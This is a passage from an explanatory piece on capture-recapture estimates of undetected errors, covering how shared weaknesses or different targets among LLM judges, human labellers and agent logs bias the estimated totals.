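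Here the estimate is 59.5, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70. Anywhere from none to 20 errors could therefore remain.

People have to confirm the errors and match duplicates before estimating the total. If 10 of the second search's 40 findings were false and only that search reported them, the correct estimate would be 45 instead of 60. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Failing to match two descriptions of the same error also raises the estimate. If reviewers matched only 15 of the 20 shared errors, the estimate would be 80 instead of 60.

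### Shared weaknesses and different targets

The calculation assumes that finding an error in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. The table shows average results for three pairs of searches, where each search finds 45 of 100 errors.

| Searches | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20.25 | 100 |
| Same weaknesses | 32.5 | 62 |
| Different targets | 8 | 253 |

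In the second row, both searches find 80% of one half of the errors and 10% of the other half. They overlap a lot, so the estimated number of unseen errors is only about five, when the true number is 42.5. In the third row, each search is good at finding errors in the half where the other is bad, so they overlap little and the estimate is far too high.

Judges often share weaknesses. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges repeated confident mistakes by a cheaper kind of judge in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

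A general prompt and a task-specific prompt given to the same judge may have both problems. The judge's lack of knowledge affects both searches, which lowers the estimate. The task-specific criteria direct one search to particular errors, which raises it. We can't tell from the overlap alone which effect is larger. Two general searches by different reviewers are easier to interpret because they are more likely to share weaknesses than to have different targets, so their estimate is probably a minimum.

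### Uses in software inspection and model evaluation

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, when Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as one catch. They applied the method to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, but could not check their estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

There are also a few uses in model evaluation. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites Hirashima, who estimated how complete an LLM's security audits were. Kansal used LLM judges to count labelling errors, but the intervals, though valid, were too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

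In another small example, two people labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 conversations in common. Chapman's formula gives about 17 faulty conversations in total, one more than the 16 they found between them. They worked from the same written definitions, so they may also have missed the same defects.

Theodoro's experiment shows how badly shared weaknesses can distort an estimate. It estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs, in a test system that recorded the true number. Two of the logs depended on components that the experiment shut down at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions. The 95% interval from these two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of roughly 330. When Theodoro compared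 the logs with the system's final state, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if another 23 runs with technical problems are counted as failures.

Two prompts given to the same judge are probably more like the two logs than like a log and the final state. A person, or a judge with different evidence, would be a better choice for the second search.
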